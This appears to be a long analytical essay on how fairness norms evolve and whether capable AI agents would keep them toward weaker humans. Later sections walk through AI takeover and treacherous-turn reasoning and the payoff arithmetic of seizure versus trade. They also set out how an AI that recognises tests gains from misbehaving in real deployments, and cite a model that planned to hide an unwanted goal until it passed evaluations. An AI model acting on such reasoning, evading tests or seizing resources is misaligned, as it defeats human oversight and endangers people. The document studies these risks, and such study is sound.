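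Rejecting a low offer helps the person who rejects it because it hurts a rival much more than it hurts her. The smaller the low offers are, the larger the group in which this works. If people divide 100 pennies and low offers are 1 penny, the limit is 100 people. Huck and Oechssler also show that a large population will almost always end up making fair offers if it consists of groups below the limit that split when they grow too large, and if people rarely change type or group.

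The people in this model want fair treatment for themselves and don't care whether anyone else gets it. They offer half only because they fear rejection, as Huck and Oechssler point out. Resentment of one's own bad treatment can therefore be a terminal motive and still not protect someone who cannot reject an offer.

Someone who minds all inequality earns less than someone who minds only her own unfair treatment. Suppose people also play dictator games and can't change their tastes from one game to the next. If partners can see her tastes, someone who minds only her own unfair treatment gains 4 dimes as a responder and loses nothing in the other roles. Someone who minds all inequality gains the same 4 dimes, but loses 4 as a proposer by offering half to people who would have accepted 1, and loses 5 as a dictator. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, found a similar result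 in a model with both games, where a strong taste for reciprocity evolved but little interest in equality as such. If the two tastes are linked, how much of each survives depends on how common each game is. Güth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, also found that the stable preferences depend on the mix of games people play.

Learning over repeated dealings can partly substitute for visibility. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell has pairs play the demand game many times, with each player learning from the partner's past claims. The players claim 2.5, 5 or 7.5 out of 10, and some of them dislike unequal divisions. In one version, these players value their own share at its size minus a quarter of the difference between the two shares. If the partner claims either 5 or 7.5, a selfish player gives in and claims 2.5 once the partner has claimed 7.5 more than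 half the time, but a fair-minded player holds out until this figure passes about 71 per cent. A greedy partner therefore has more time to learn to claim half. In Torsell's simulations, fair-minded players do better than selfish ones and take over the population under a wide range of evolutionary rules.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares selfish and fairness-based ways of learning. A selfish learner makes a small random change to its strategy and keeps the change if its own payoff rises. A fairness-based learner tends to keep changes that raise the pair's total payoff when the players' payoffs are about equal, and changes that narrow the gap when they aren't. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent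 of runs. When one of the pair used the fairness-based rule, they nearly always reached mutual cooperation.

The fairness-based learner learns to cooperate conditionally, in a way that makes cooperation its selfish partner's best reply. Selfish learners do better with fewer than about 20 opportunities to learn, but fairness-based learners replace them after about 60. The fairness-based learner needs to seek both the highest total payoff and equality, because a learner that seeks only the highest total lets its partner exploit it, and one that seeks only equality may settle for equally low payoffs. Selfish learning can also survive in games where selfish pairs already reach the highest total, even if they divide it very unequally. In this model, selection favors fairness because it prevents waste, and equality alone brings no advantage.

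### Partly Kantian preferences

Concern for others can also spread among strangers with hidden preferences if like tends to meet like. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, considered people who care partly about their own payoff and partly about doing what would be best if everyone did it. The second aim resembles Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow. If π(x, y) is the payoff from doing x when the partner does y, such a person maximises

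(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where κ is her degree of morality. She is purely selfish if κ is 0 and purely Kantian if it is 1. According to Alger and Weibull, evolution favours the degree of morality that equals the correlation in who meets whom. This is the coefficient e from Skyrms's bargaining model, measured when newcomers are rare.

In Skyrms's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the selfish part of this sum by 1 − κ and raises the Kantian part by κ, so a person cooperates when κ is above one-half. A few cooperators among defectors earn 3 with probability e and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2e. The defectors get 2, so the cooperators do better exactly when e is above one-half. A person whose κ equals e already chooses what would earn a rare newcomer the most, so newcomers can't do better. For siblings who each take after one parent at random, e is one-half.

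A partly Kantian person may also give money to someone who can't reward her. Suppose chance gives one of two people 90 and the other 10, and well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. The richer person gives nothing if κ is below one-ninth, about 23 if κ is one-half, and 40 if κ is 1, which leaves them equal. But this result assumes that each was equally likely to be poor, so it doesn't cover someone who would always have been poor, such as a person disabled from birth.

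A Kantian motive also differs from concern for the other person, and can leave that person worse off than selfishness would. In another example from Alger and Weibull, two people each choose between two options. If they choose differently, whoever picks the first option gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose the same option, both get nothing. In a country where everyone picks the first, a selfish visitor picks the second, so the host gets 2. A Kantian visitor asks what would be best if both followed the same rule and therefore tosses a coin, which gives the host only 1 on average.

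*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the main result and a way to repair the result, but the repaired version also fails if people can randomise or coordinate on unequal roles. If they can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Meeting one's own kind may therefore favour some concern for others without favouring this form of it.

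The theory also predicts where concern will stop. Alger and Weibull imagine classes of 100 business students. In one class, a teacher's new ideas about ethics influence 40 students. If half of all partnerships are between classmates, the correlation is about 0.2, and the theory predicts that people who can't tell where a partner studied will have that degree of morality towards everyone. If they can tell, the predicted degree rises to about 0.39 with classmates and falls to zero with everyone else.

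### What people do in experiments

In the ultimatum game, proposers offer about 40 per cent of the money on average, according to a review by Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen (2004). In the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) puts average giving at about 28 per cent, with 36 per cent of dictators giving nothing. The reviews cover different experiments, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much fear of rejection adds to offers. That fear is reasonable, since responders rejected more than half of all offers below a quarter of the money in a tally of earlier experiments that Huck and Oechssler cite.

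The 28 per cent may not measure concern for fairness. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) arranged a dictator game so that even the experimenters couldn't know who had given what, nearly two-thirds of dictators gave nothing.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested the motive more directly in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In their basic game, dictators could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or choose $5 for each. Of 19 dictators, 14 chose the equal division. In a second version, dictators knew their own payoffs but not whether a coin toss had swapped the other person's $1 and $5. They could find out by clicking a button, which cost them nothing, but 14 of the 32 didn't click. Among the 16 whose payoffs were the same as in the basic game, only six chose the equal division.

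Someone who wants the other person to get a fair share has good reason to click to find out what that person will receive. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who share do so because they don't want to appear unfair to themselves or others. That motive can operate without a reward from the recipient, but it protects the recipient only weakly if the giver can avoid learning what happens. The samples were small, and more than half the givers chose to find out.

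People also give up money to resist unfairness. McAvoy and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which participants played a long Prisoner's Dilemma against a program without knowing it was one. The program was either generous or extortionate. Participants would have earned the most by always cooperating with either version, but with the extortionate one this would have earned their opponent much more than them. Cooperation with the generous program rose from about 31 per cent in the first three rounds to 85 per cent in the last three. With the extortionate program it was still only 33 per cent at the end. The difference disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer, so they seem to have objected to another person earning more than they did.

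Norms of fairness also vary between societies. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Joseph Henrich and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru, who almost never rejected low offers, to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together. Henrich and colleagues (2010) found that people in communities that bought more of their food also gave more to anonymous recipients in the dictator game. These are correlations, but they are hard to reconcile with an inborn preference for equal shares that is equally strong everywhere.

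Researchers disagree about why people treat strangers fairly. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, describe "strong reciprocity" as a willingness to repay gifts and punish unfairness even in anonymous encounters with strangers one will never meet again. They argue that neither family ties nor the usual benefits of reciprocity and reputation explain it satisfactorily. Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) replied with a model in which people can't be sure that an encounter is the last. With Skyrms's payoffs, a player who cooperates in a one-off game loses 1. If the game is repeated, the partner plays Tit for Tat and the chance of each further round is 0.9, a player who always defects gains 1 in the first round but loses an average of 9 later, a net loss of 8. Someone who can't tell which game she is in should therefore cooperate if the chance that it is the repeated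 one is above one-ninth.

Fehr and Henrich point out that people can tell one-off dealings from repeated ones and behave differently in them. This shows that people respond to the prospect of future dealings, but not that they ignore it completely when an experimenter tells them there will be none. The dispute is mainly about where the motive came from. If Delton and colleagues are right, fairness to strangers began as a sensible response to uncertainty about future dealings, but a person who is fair today may still not be thinking about future rewards.

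### How deep a motive is and how far it reaches

A landowner who cares about fairness for its own sake may care only about fairness to his own tenants. The depth of a motive depends on whether he values fairness terminally or only as a means. Its reach depends on whom it covers. A motive can be deep without reaching far, or reach far without being deep:

| | Fair only to his own tenants | Fair to everyone |
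|---|---|---|
| As a means | He wants to keep his tenants | An inspector checks all his dealings |
| For its own sake | He cares how his tenants fare | He cares how anyone fares |

A landowner who treats his tenants fairly only because he fears an inspector may start cheating them as soon as the inspector leaves. One who cares about his tenants will keep treating them fairly, but he may not care at all about strangers. To be impartial, a landowner would have to care how everyone fares.

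In most models where terminal motives spread, the motives that spread are narrow. Resentment covers a person's own share, constrained maximisation covers people who would cooperate in return, and partly Kantian concern covers the group in which people meet others like themselves. People show a similar pattern. *Parochial altruism in humans* (2006), by Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr, reports an experiment in which members of two groups in Papua New Guinea watched dictator games and could pay to punish selfish dictators. Observers punished more severely when the victim came from their own group. They had nothing to gain from punishing, so their concern for fairness was probably sincere, but it protected outsiders less.

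Frank's theory suggests one way a motive for fairness might come to extend to weaker parties. A landowner who continues to support a frail tenant can expect nothing in return from him, so healthy tenants may see the support as evidence of good character and prefer to work for that landowner. But if a reputation for kindness is worth more than the support costs, a selfish landowner will also provide support whenever others are likely to notice. If the reputation is worth less, kindness leaves the kind landowner poorer, and selection works against him. Kindness to the frail can be both profitable and a reliable sign of character if selfish landowners underestimate how often others will notice, or if character shows in ways they can't fake.

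## Would capable AI agents adopt fairness norms only as a means?

People learn fairness from others who can reward or punish them, and many come to value it for its own sake. An AI system gets its aims from training, and several writers expect a capable one to treat fairness only as a means. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that operate unless something explicitly counteracts them.

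Omohundro's example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot can't win if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power and money for chess tutors could also help it win. Omohundro thinks that if others have these resources, the robot will be motivated to get them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Its goal gives it no reason to prefer trade unless trade works better.

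The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not care about anyone's interests. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found such arguments compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to formalise them in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

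In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that a weak AI with unfriendly goals has reason to cooperate with humans until it is strong enough to succeed without them. He called its change of behaviour at that point a treacherous turn.

Combined with the theory of repeated games, these claims suggest that humans could lose the protection of fairness norms:

1. Agents in lasting interaction do better by keeping fairness norms.
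2. Capable agents learn what pays.
3. Agents keep what they learned because it pays only where it pays.
4. An AI far stronger than humans would gain little from their cooperation.
5. Humans would therefore lose the norm's protection.

Axelrod and Binmore defend versions of the first premise. Omohundro and Bostrom support the second. Bostrom's treacherous turn illustrates the third, and he accepts the fourth once an AI has become strong enough. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think trade could keep the peace between humans and many kinds of AI, but they too accept the fourth premise for the most powerful systems.

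The first premise is too strong, since repeated dealing also supports unfair equilibria. But correcting it doesn't help humans, because they would then have less protection to begin with. The second premise is plausible almost by definition, so the argument depends mainly on the third and fourth.

The conclusion doesn't imply that the AI would harm anyone, since an AI with no reason to be fair to humans might simply ignore them. If Omohundro's claim about resources is right, this is less likely, because humans use land and energy that would be useful for almost any other goal.

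### Disposition or calculation

According to the third premise, an agent follows a norm now for the same reason it learned the norm. Evolution can make these reasons differ, as it does with resentment of low offers.

Training could have a similar effect on AI systems. Suppose developers train two systems on 100 bargaining games, in each of which the system divides ten coins with a partner who can retaliate. One system always divides equally. The other works out how much it can keep without provoking retaliation, which in these games also leads it to divide equally. Both systems score the same, so their scores would not lead training to favour either.

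Suppose that five of the partners can't retaliate, and that a system scores a point for each coin it keeps. The first system, which is fair, keeps five coins every time and scores 500. The second, which is calculating, takes nine coins from each powerless partner and scores 520, so training favours it. If the developers deduct ten points each time a system exploits someone, the second system's score falls to 470, and training favours the fair system. But a calculating system that anticipated the deduction would share equally in all 100 games and again score the same as the fair one. Penalties can therefore remove crude exploitation, but they don't show whether the remaining system is fair or shares equally only because it expects someone to check.

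Language models also learn from more than bargaining. Developers first train them to predict text that people have written, which includes haggling and threats as well as religious commandments, Kant's ethics and arguments for the rights of disabled people. Further training can reinforce some of these patterns over others. A model trained this way starts very differently from Omohundro's chess robot, which has one goal and encounters people only as obstacles or suppliers. But a model can predict what an impartial person would write without itself weighing people's interests impartially.

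Salib and Goldstein think nobody yet knows how to reliably make an AI pursue the goals humans want it to have. They cite an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately gave a version of its model Claude an unwanted goal. In its written reasoning, the model planned to hide the goal until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment shows that an AI can behave well while having such a motive, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

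The philosopher Peter Railton is more hopeful. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he argues that artificial agents could learn to respond to the ethically relevant features of a situation, such as whether an action would hurt someone or betray their trust. Children learn this partly from explicit rules, but largely by interacting with other people and finding out how their actions affect them. Railton thinks artificial agents could also learn it by interacting with humans and one another, even if they don't count as full moral agents.

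This is a plausible account of how an AI could come to recognise people's interests. To be fair, it would also have to give those interests weight, which a swindler can fail to do while recognising them. If every human the AI deals with can object to bad treatment, its experience fits the rule "treat people fairly" and the rule "treat people fairly while they can object" equally well. To learn the first rule, it would need to deal with people who can't object, and others would have to correct it when it treated those people unfairly.

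Omohundro's own theory gives some support to Railton's hope. He expects an AI to resist changes to its goals, because they would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. The chess robot would resist attempts to make it care about draughts as well, since it would then play less chess. By the same reasoning, an AI that had come to value fairness for its own sake while it was weak would try to keep that value as it grew stronger. If it had learned to value only its own success, it would protect that goal instead.

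Bostrom describes how an agent whose goals others can verify might adopt keeping agreements as a final goal so that they will trust it. Omohundro similarly suggests that a "criminal" system might accept law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. In both cases a final goal would begin as a means, which is a direct counterexample to the third premise. But the agent would have no reason to adopt such a goal for the benefit of those whose trust is of no use to it.

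The third premise therefore holds for some ways of training an AI and fails for others. It is a serious possibility, because both kinds of AI would have a record of dealing fairly with partners who could retaliate.

### When would a stronger AI trade?

The fourth premise concerns what an AI would gain by cooperating compared with attacking, a comparison central to Shulman's (2010) *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. An AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so is less likely to succeed if it attacks, and it also has less reason to try.

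Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three levels of power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, moderate-power systems would take a real risk by attacking, and high-power systems could reliably overpower humanity. In one example, a war between humans and AIs destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 per cent from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

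The table extends this example to stronger AIs. The last column gives the Nash solution, with war as the disagreement point.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources lost in war | Humans' expected share from war | Most the AI would leave humans | Humans' share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% | 28% | 18% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
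| 99% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% |

Even an AI that is almost certain to win a war against humans has reason to leave them something if the war would destroy things it could use. But the less it stands to lose from war, the less it needs to leave them. A peace that both sides prefer to war may therefore be very unequal, as the ceiling formula showed for a landowner and his tenant.

A weaker party can improve its position by making itself harder to attack. In the abstract of his talk *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), Omohundro suggests that some weaker entities could coexist with stronger ones because it is easier to pose difficult problems than to solve them. This relies on a widely believed but unproved conjecture in computer science. Encryption is a familiar example, since a small computer can lock a file that a much larger one can't open. But Omohundro has in mind entities that can redesign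 their own physical structure. Humans can't redesign their bodies, and they can't encrypt physical resources such as farmland.

Trade gives a stronger AI a more positive reason for peace. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour, and an accountant, Betty, who would charge $300 to spend an hour on Alice's taxes. Alice could do them herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees, so she is better off hiring Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage in doing taxes even though Alice is faster.

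An AI could have the same reason to hire humans, however much better it was at every task. Suppose its goal is to discover prime numbers, and its only scarce resource is computer chips. Any chip time it spends controlling a maintenance robot is time it can't spend on primes. Humans can maintain its servers without using any chips, so the AI gains by hiring them.

The result changes if the AI is short of energy. Suppose a robot uses 2 units of energy to repair a server, while a human uses 5 to live and work during the repair. The AI then does better using the robot. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a more powerful AI might find new sources of energy, which would make chips the main constraint again.

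Comparative advantage shows that trade can be better for the AI than having nothing to do with humans, but not that trade is better than seizing what they own. Suppose an AI gains 3 units a year from trading with a group of humans but would gain 10 a year from taking their land and energy. If the AI is sure to win and values each year's gains at 0.95 of the previous year's, seizure is worth (10 − 3)/(1 − 0.95) = 140 units more than trade. The AI then has reason to keep trading only if it would lose more than 140 units by attacking, equal to 14 years' income from the land and energy. If trade also gained it 10 units a year, even a very small loss from attacking would give it reason to keep trading.

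So the fourth premise is false for some AIs that are much stronger than humans, including some that are better at every task. It is true if humans can neither impose serious losses on an AI that attacks them nor offer it services worth more than the resources humans use.

### What differs when the agents are software

Unlike people, who can't read one another's intentions, programs can sometimes read one another. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

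With Skyrms's payoffs, two such programs cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the first player earns at most 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and it doesn't require repetition, reputation or goodwill.

This rule is fragile, because two programs that differ by a single space would defect against each other. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a less fragile one. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. Two copies of the program always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation. With Skyrms's payoffs, an opponent that cooperates loses 1 but gains 2(1 − ε) from the copied cooperation, so cooperation is its best reply whenever ε is below one-half.

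Tennenholtz also proved a version of the folk theorem for such programs, with the minimax payoff again as the floor. So inspectable code makes cooperation easier among agents that can hurt one another by refusing to cooperate, but it doesn't raise the floor for a party whose refusal does no harm. Humans can't submit a readable program, though they can publish laws and procedures that make their behaviour more predictable.

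Present AI systems aren't transparent in Tennenholtz's sense either. A developer can copy a neural network and look at every number in it without being able to tell why it behaves as it does. But the developer can run the copy in simulated situations, much as Oesterheld's program simulates its opponent. This check works only if the system behaves in simulation as it would in reality.

#### Tests that look real

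An AI that can't tell tests from real opportunities has a self-interested reason to behave well. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 50 to it, a successful seizure is worth 100, and attempting a seizure during a test leads to a shutdown worth 0. If a proportion t of its apparent opportunities are tests, attempting a seizure has an expected value of 100(1 − t), so the AI cooperates when t is above one-half.

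That protection weakens if the AI learns to recognise tests. Suppose 60 of every 100 opportunities are tests and it recognises 48 of them. Of the 52 that still look real, only 12 are tests, so seizure is worth about 77. To restore the incentive, developers would need to run more than five tests for each real opportunity. Salib and Goldstein cite research suggesting that some models already conceal unwanted goals when developers test them.

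#### Copies and coalitions

Copies of one model are as close to perfectly correlated as agents can be. Salib and Goldstein argue that millions of them may behave like a single decision-maker if they have the same goal and can coordinate. Omohundro expects slightly less unity. He thinks a copy would still usually try to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

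Humans could be less safe if copies of an AI agent cooperate easily, because copies that share a goal have no reason to boycott one that cheats a human to advance that goal.

AIs with different goals might be more useful allies. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that secure property is a focal point, meaning a rule people settle on because each expects the others to. Secure property doesn't depend on affection, military power or even trade. Even if human labour became worthless and people lived entirely on what they owned, Guive thinks that taking their property would weaken property rights in general and so threaten the AIs' own possessions.

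*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore that of humans, who would pose little threat. People don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs, and an AI likewise need not distrust another AI for robbing humans.

Both rules could be equilibria, like the customs that include or exclude permanently inactive members in Vanderschraaf's game. AIs could also easily tell humans from AIs, so they could exclude humans with few mistakes. Guive's argument is stronger if the AIs themselves differ greatly in power. An AI that would gain 10 from robbing humans does better to object if the precedent creates a 2 per cent risk of losing its own property, worth 1,000, but does better to join in if the risk is only 0.5 per cent. Joint ownership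 would also help protect humans, since an AI can't easily seize a company that belongs to humans and other AIs together.

#### Sudden changes in power

Software can improve, or multiply, much faster than a person or a country. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a rapid shift in power can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off, because the rising side can't credibly promise to be generous later.

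Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that and give the winner the rest. Humans have an even chance of winning today, but only a one-in-ten chance from next year on. If they fight now, they can expect an average of 40 units a year. If they wait, the AI will leave them at most 28 a year from next year on, since it could expect 72 from war. Even if it gives them all 100 units this year, they average only 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 28 = 35.2 when each year counts for 0.9 of the one before. So they have reason to attack at once, and an AI that expects this has reason to attack first.

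### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein think the law makes such a conflict more likely. AI systems are property, so a company can shut down or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own. The company usually has reason to do so, because an AI that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. An AI that anticipates this has reason to resist, and governments would probably side with the owner.

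Salib and Goldstein model the result as a Prisoner's Dilemma between humans and AIs. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Legal duties alone wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects to lose everything has little to fear from further punishment. A right not to be shut down would burden humans without benefiting them, so AIs would have reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting it. The two sides also couldn't make an enforceable contract not to attack each other, since no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack.

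Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. In their model, each such trade earns both sides 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have gained by attacking. *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that legal rights would give AIs an incentive not to rebel or steal. Both arguments rest on the benefit to humans and don't depend on whether AIs can suffer.

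The right to sue is included because being useful to others doesn't always keep people safe. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which singled out wealthy Jewish merchants because it could seize their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, but the king and nobility could do little to stop the persecution. The case also counts against relying on trade to protect humans, who would be in the Jewish merchants' position if AIs became the stronger side.

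#### How much trade is enough?

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their model and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is too optimistic, because if the parties discount the future too heavily, no number of trades is enough. If each trade counts for d times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the parties could discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but with one a month the limit is about 0.7 per cent.

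Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack. As Salib and Goldstein recognise, it turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. If lasting trade is worth V to each side, and p is the chance that the other side cooperates, cooperation is the better choice when

p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

Each side must be 99.9 per cent sure of the other when V is 5,001, but a chance of one in six is enough when V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still easily control AIs and take everything they produce. Humans would be giving something up, so this would be a more believable sign of their intentions than a promise.

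Their historical evidence is encouraging but indirect. They report that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies are of human groups, whose abilities differ far less than those of humans and a very powerful AI might.

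#### Objections

Owning property could make AIs more dangerous, because an AI capable of attacking might use the money it earns to prepare. Salib and Goldstein reply that, without rights, a moderately powerful AI would probably attack anyway, so in the worst case rights only delay the conflict. They admit the delay could make things worse if the AI used it to become too strong to resist.

To prevent this, they would deny AIs any general right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities. They would also forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and require them to disclose how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if it had done no harm yet. Humans could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover, which would harm an AI far more than it would harm humans.

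These rules reduce the risk only while humans can enforce them. Someone has to notice a hidden copy or an unreported improvement, and the AI must still have something to lose when they do.

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* reports a different worry from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that legal personhood would allow highly successful corporations with no humans behind them, which could lobby politicians and sue people. The narrow rights that Salib and Goldstein propose don't include a vote or free speech, but wealth can bring political influence without either. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) objects that the rich have long used corporate personhood to gain privileges and escape accountability, and that extending personhood to robots would make this worse. This is a good reason to keep developers liable for the harm their systems do, whatever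 rights the systems have.

Companies may also have little reason to build AIs that keep what they earn, a problem Salib discusses in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025). A developer could ask for a share of an AI's income, but a larger share would leave the AI with less to gain from peaceful trade and more reason to escape the arrangement.

Treating humanity as a single player also leaves out the possibility that an AI could trade with the people who maintain its servers and own its chip factories, while seizing the land of people who do neither. The useful people could protect the others by refusing to trade with an AI that robbed anyone. But if they cared only about their own gains, they would have no more reason to do so than the contributors in Vanderschraaf's game have to include people who will never contribute.

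## How do current AI agents treat equals and weaker parties?

An AI agent that treats partners fairly when they can retaliate may be fair or may only be avoiding retaliation, so researchers have begun to give one agent in a game more power than the others. Most of these games use language models, while earlier experiments used agents not trained on human writing.

Those agents learned by reinforcement, which means they tried actions and came to repeat the ones that brought reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had two agents collect apples in a simple computer world. Each could fire a beam that removed the other for a while. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire often when apples were scarce. In both cases, they had learned whatever increased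 their own reward.

Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*, gave some agents an extra penalty for unequal rewards. Groups that included these agents looked after shared resources better. The agents valued equality for its own sake, but only because the researchers built that value in.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Raphael Koster and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to divide the returns of a joint investment among four human players, one of whom often had more to invest than the others. The agent learned a rule that partly made up for the initial inequality, and most players preferred it to the alternatives. But the researchers had trained the agent to win votes, and the weaker parties, the players with less to invest, outnumbered the richer one, so the goal of winning votes would be enough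 to explain why the agent treated them well.

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues brought language models into this research with GovSim, a simulation described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five copies of the same language model catch fish from a shared lake. The stock doubles each month up to a limit, and the copies can talk between catches. Most models soon emptied the lake, and even the best kept the fish from running out in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did, which resembles the Kantian reasoning in Alger and Weibull's model.

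### A shared pool with a king

All the agents in GovSim have the same powers. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, introduced a similar simulation, called SovSIM, in which one agent can have more power than the rest. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. What they leave in the pool doubles after each round, up to the cap of $120, but if they leave less than $12 the pool is lost for good. In each round an agent's payoff is

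(amount it takes)/3 + (amount everyone leaves)/4.

If all four take $15, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and each earns 5 + 15 = 20 per round. If all four take $30, each earns only 10 and the pool is gone.

The game has four versions, three of which follow the human experiment with bosses and kings:

- **Equals.** All four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
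- **King.** Three peasants choose first, and the king can then take everything that is left.
- **King who can lie.** The king also tells the peasants how much is in the pool, and they can't check.

The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
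| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the six models sustained the pool in every run among equals, but survival fell by an average of 76.7 per cent with a king. Borah also tested five other models, all of which sustained the pool as equals. With a king, Gemini 3.1 Flash still sustained it in every run, DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 60 per cent of runs, and Mistral Large 3, Grok 4.1 and Gemma 3 27B never did.

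The word "king" might have led the models to act out a familiar story, so Borah repeated the king game with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, calling the players Agents A to D. The results hardly changed. The preprint's sample is a bigger weakness. Each model played each version only five times, at a temperature of zero, which means it always chose the most likely words, so the runs were often nearly identical. All five of Llama's king games, for example, ended after exactly two rounds, so they provide little more evidence than one game would. At higher temperatures, GPT-4o's pool survived in four runs out of five instead of all five.

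### Greed, fear and foresight

A king who empties the pool early also hurts himself. Suppose each peasant takes $12 per round, as GPT-4o's peasants did in one run, leaving the king $84. If he takes it all, he earns 28 and the game is over. If he takes $24 and leaves $60, he earns 8 + 15 = 23, and the pool recovers. If he did this for 11 rounds and took everything in the last, he would earn 11 × 23 + 28 = 281. A selfish king who planned ahead would wait until the last round to empty the pool.

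Many of the kings were poor planners. One GPT-4o mini king found $78 in the pool and took $72, which earned it 25.5 and destroyed the pool. Yet when Borah asked six of the models to choose between grabbing everything and a sustainable plan with a higher total payoff, each chose the sustainable plan at least 92 per cent of the time. They could recognise the better plan but often didn't follow it in the game. The collapses therefore don't show that these kings were pursuing their own interests, let alone at the peasants' expense.

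The peasants contributed to some of the collapses. In GPT-5's king games, they took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in about 64 per cent of their choices, usually starting by the second round. According to Borah, they often wrote that restraint was futile when the king could take whatever they left. Such fear can destroy cooperation even if the king would have held back.

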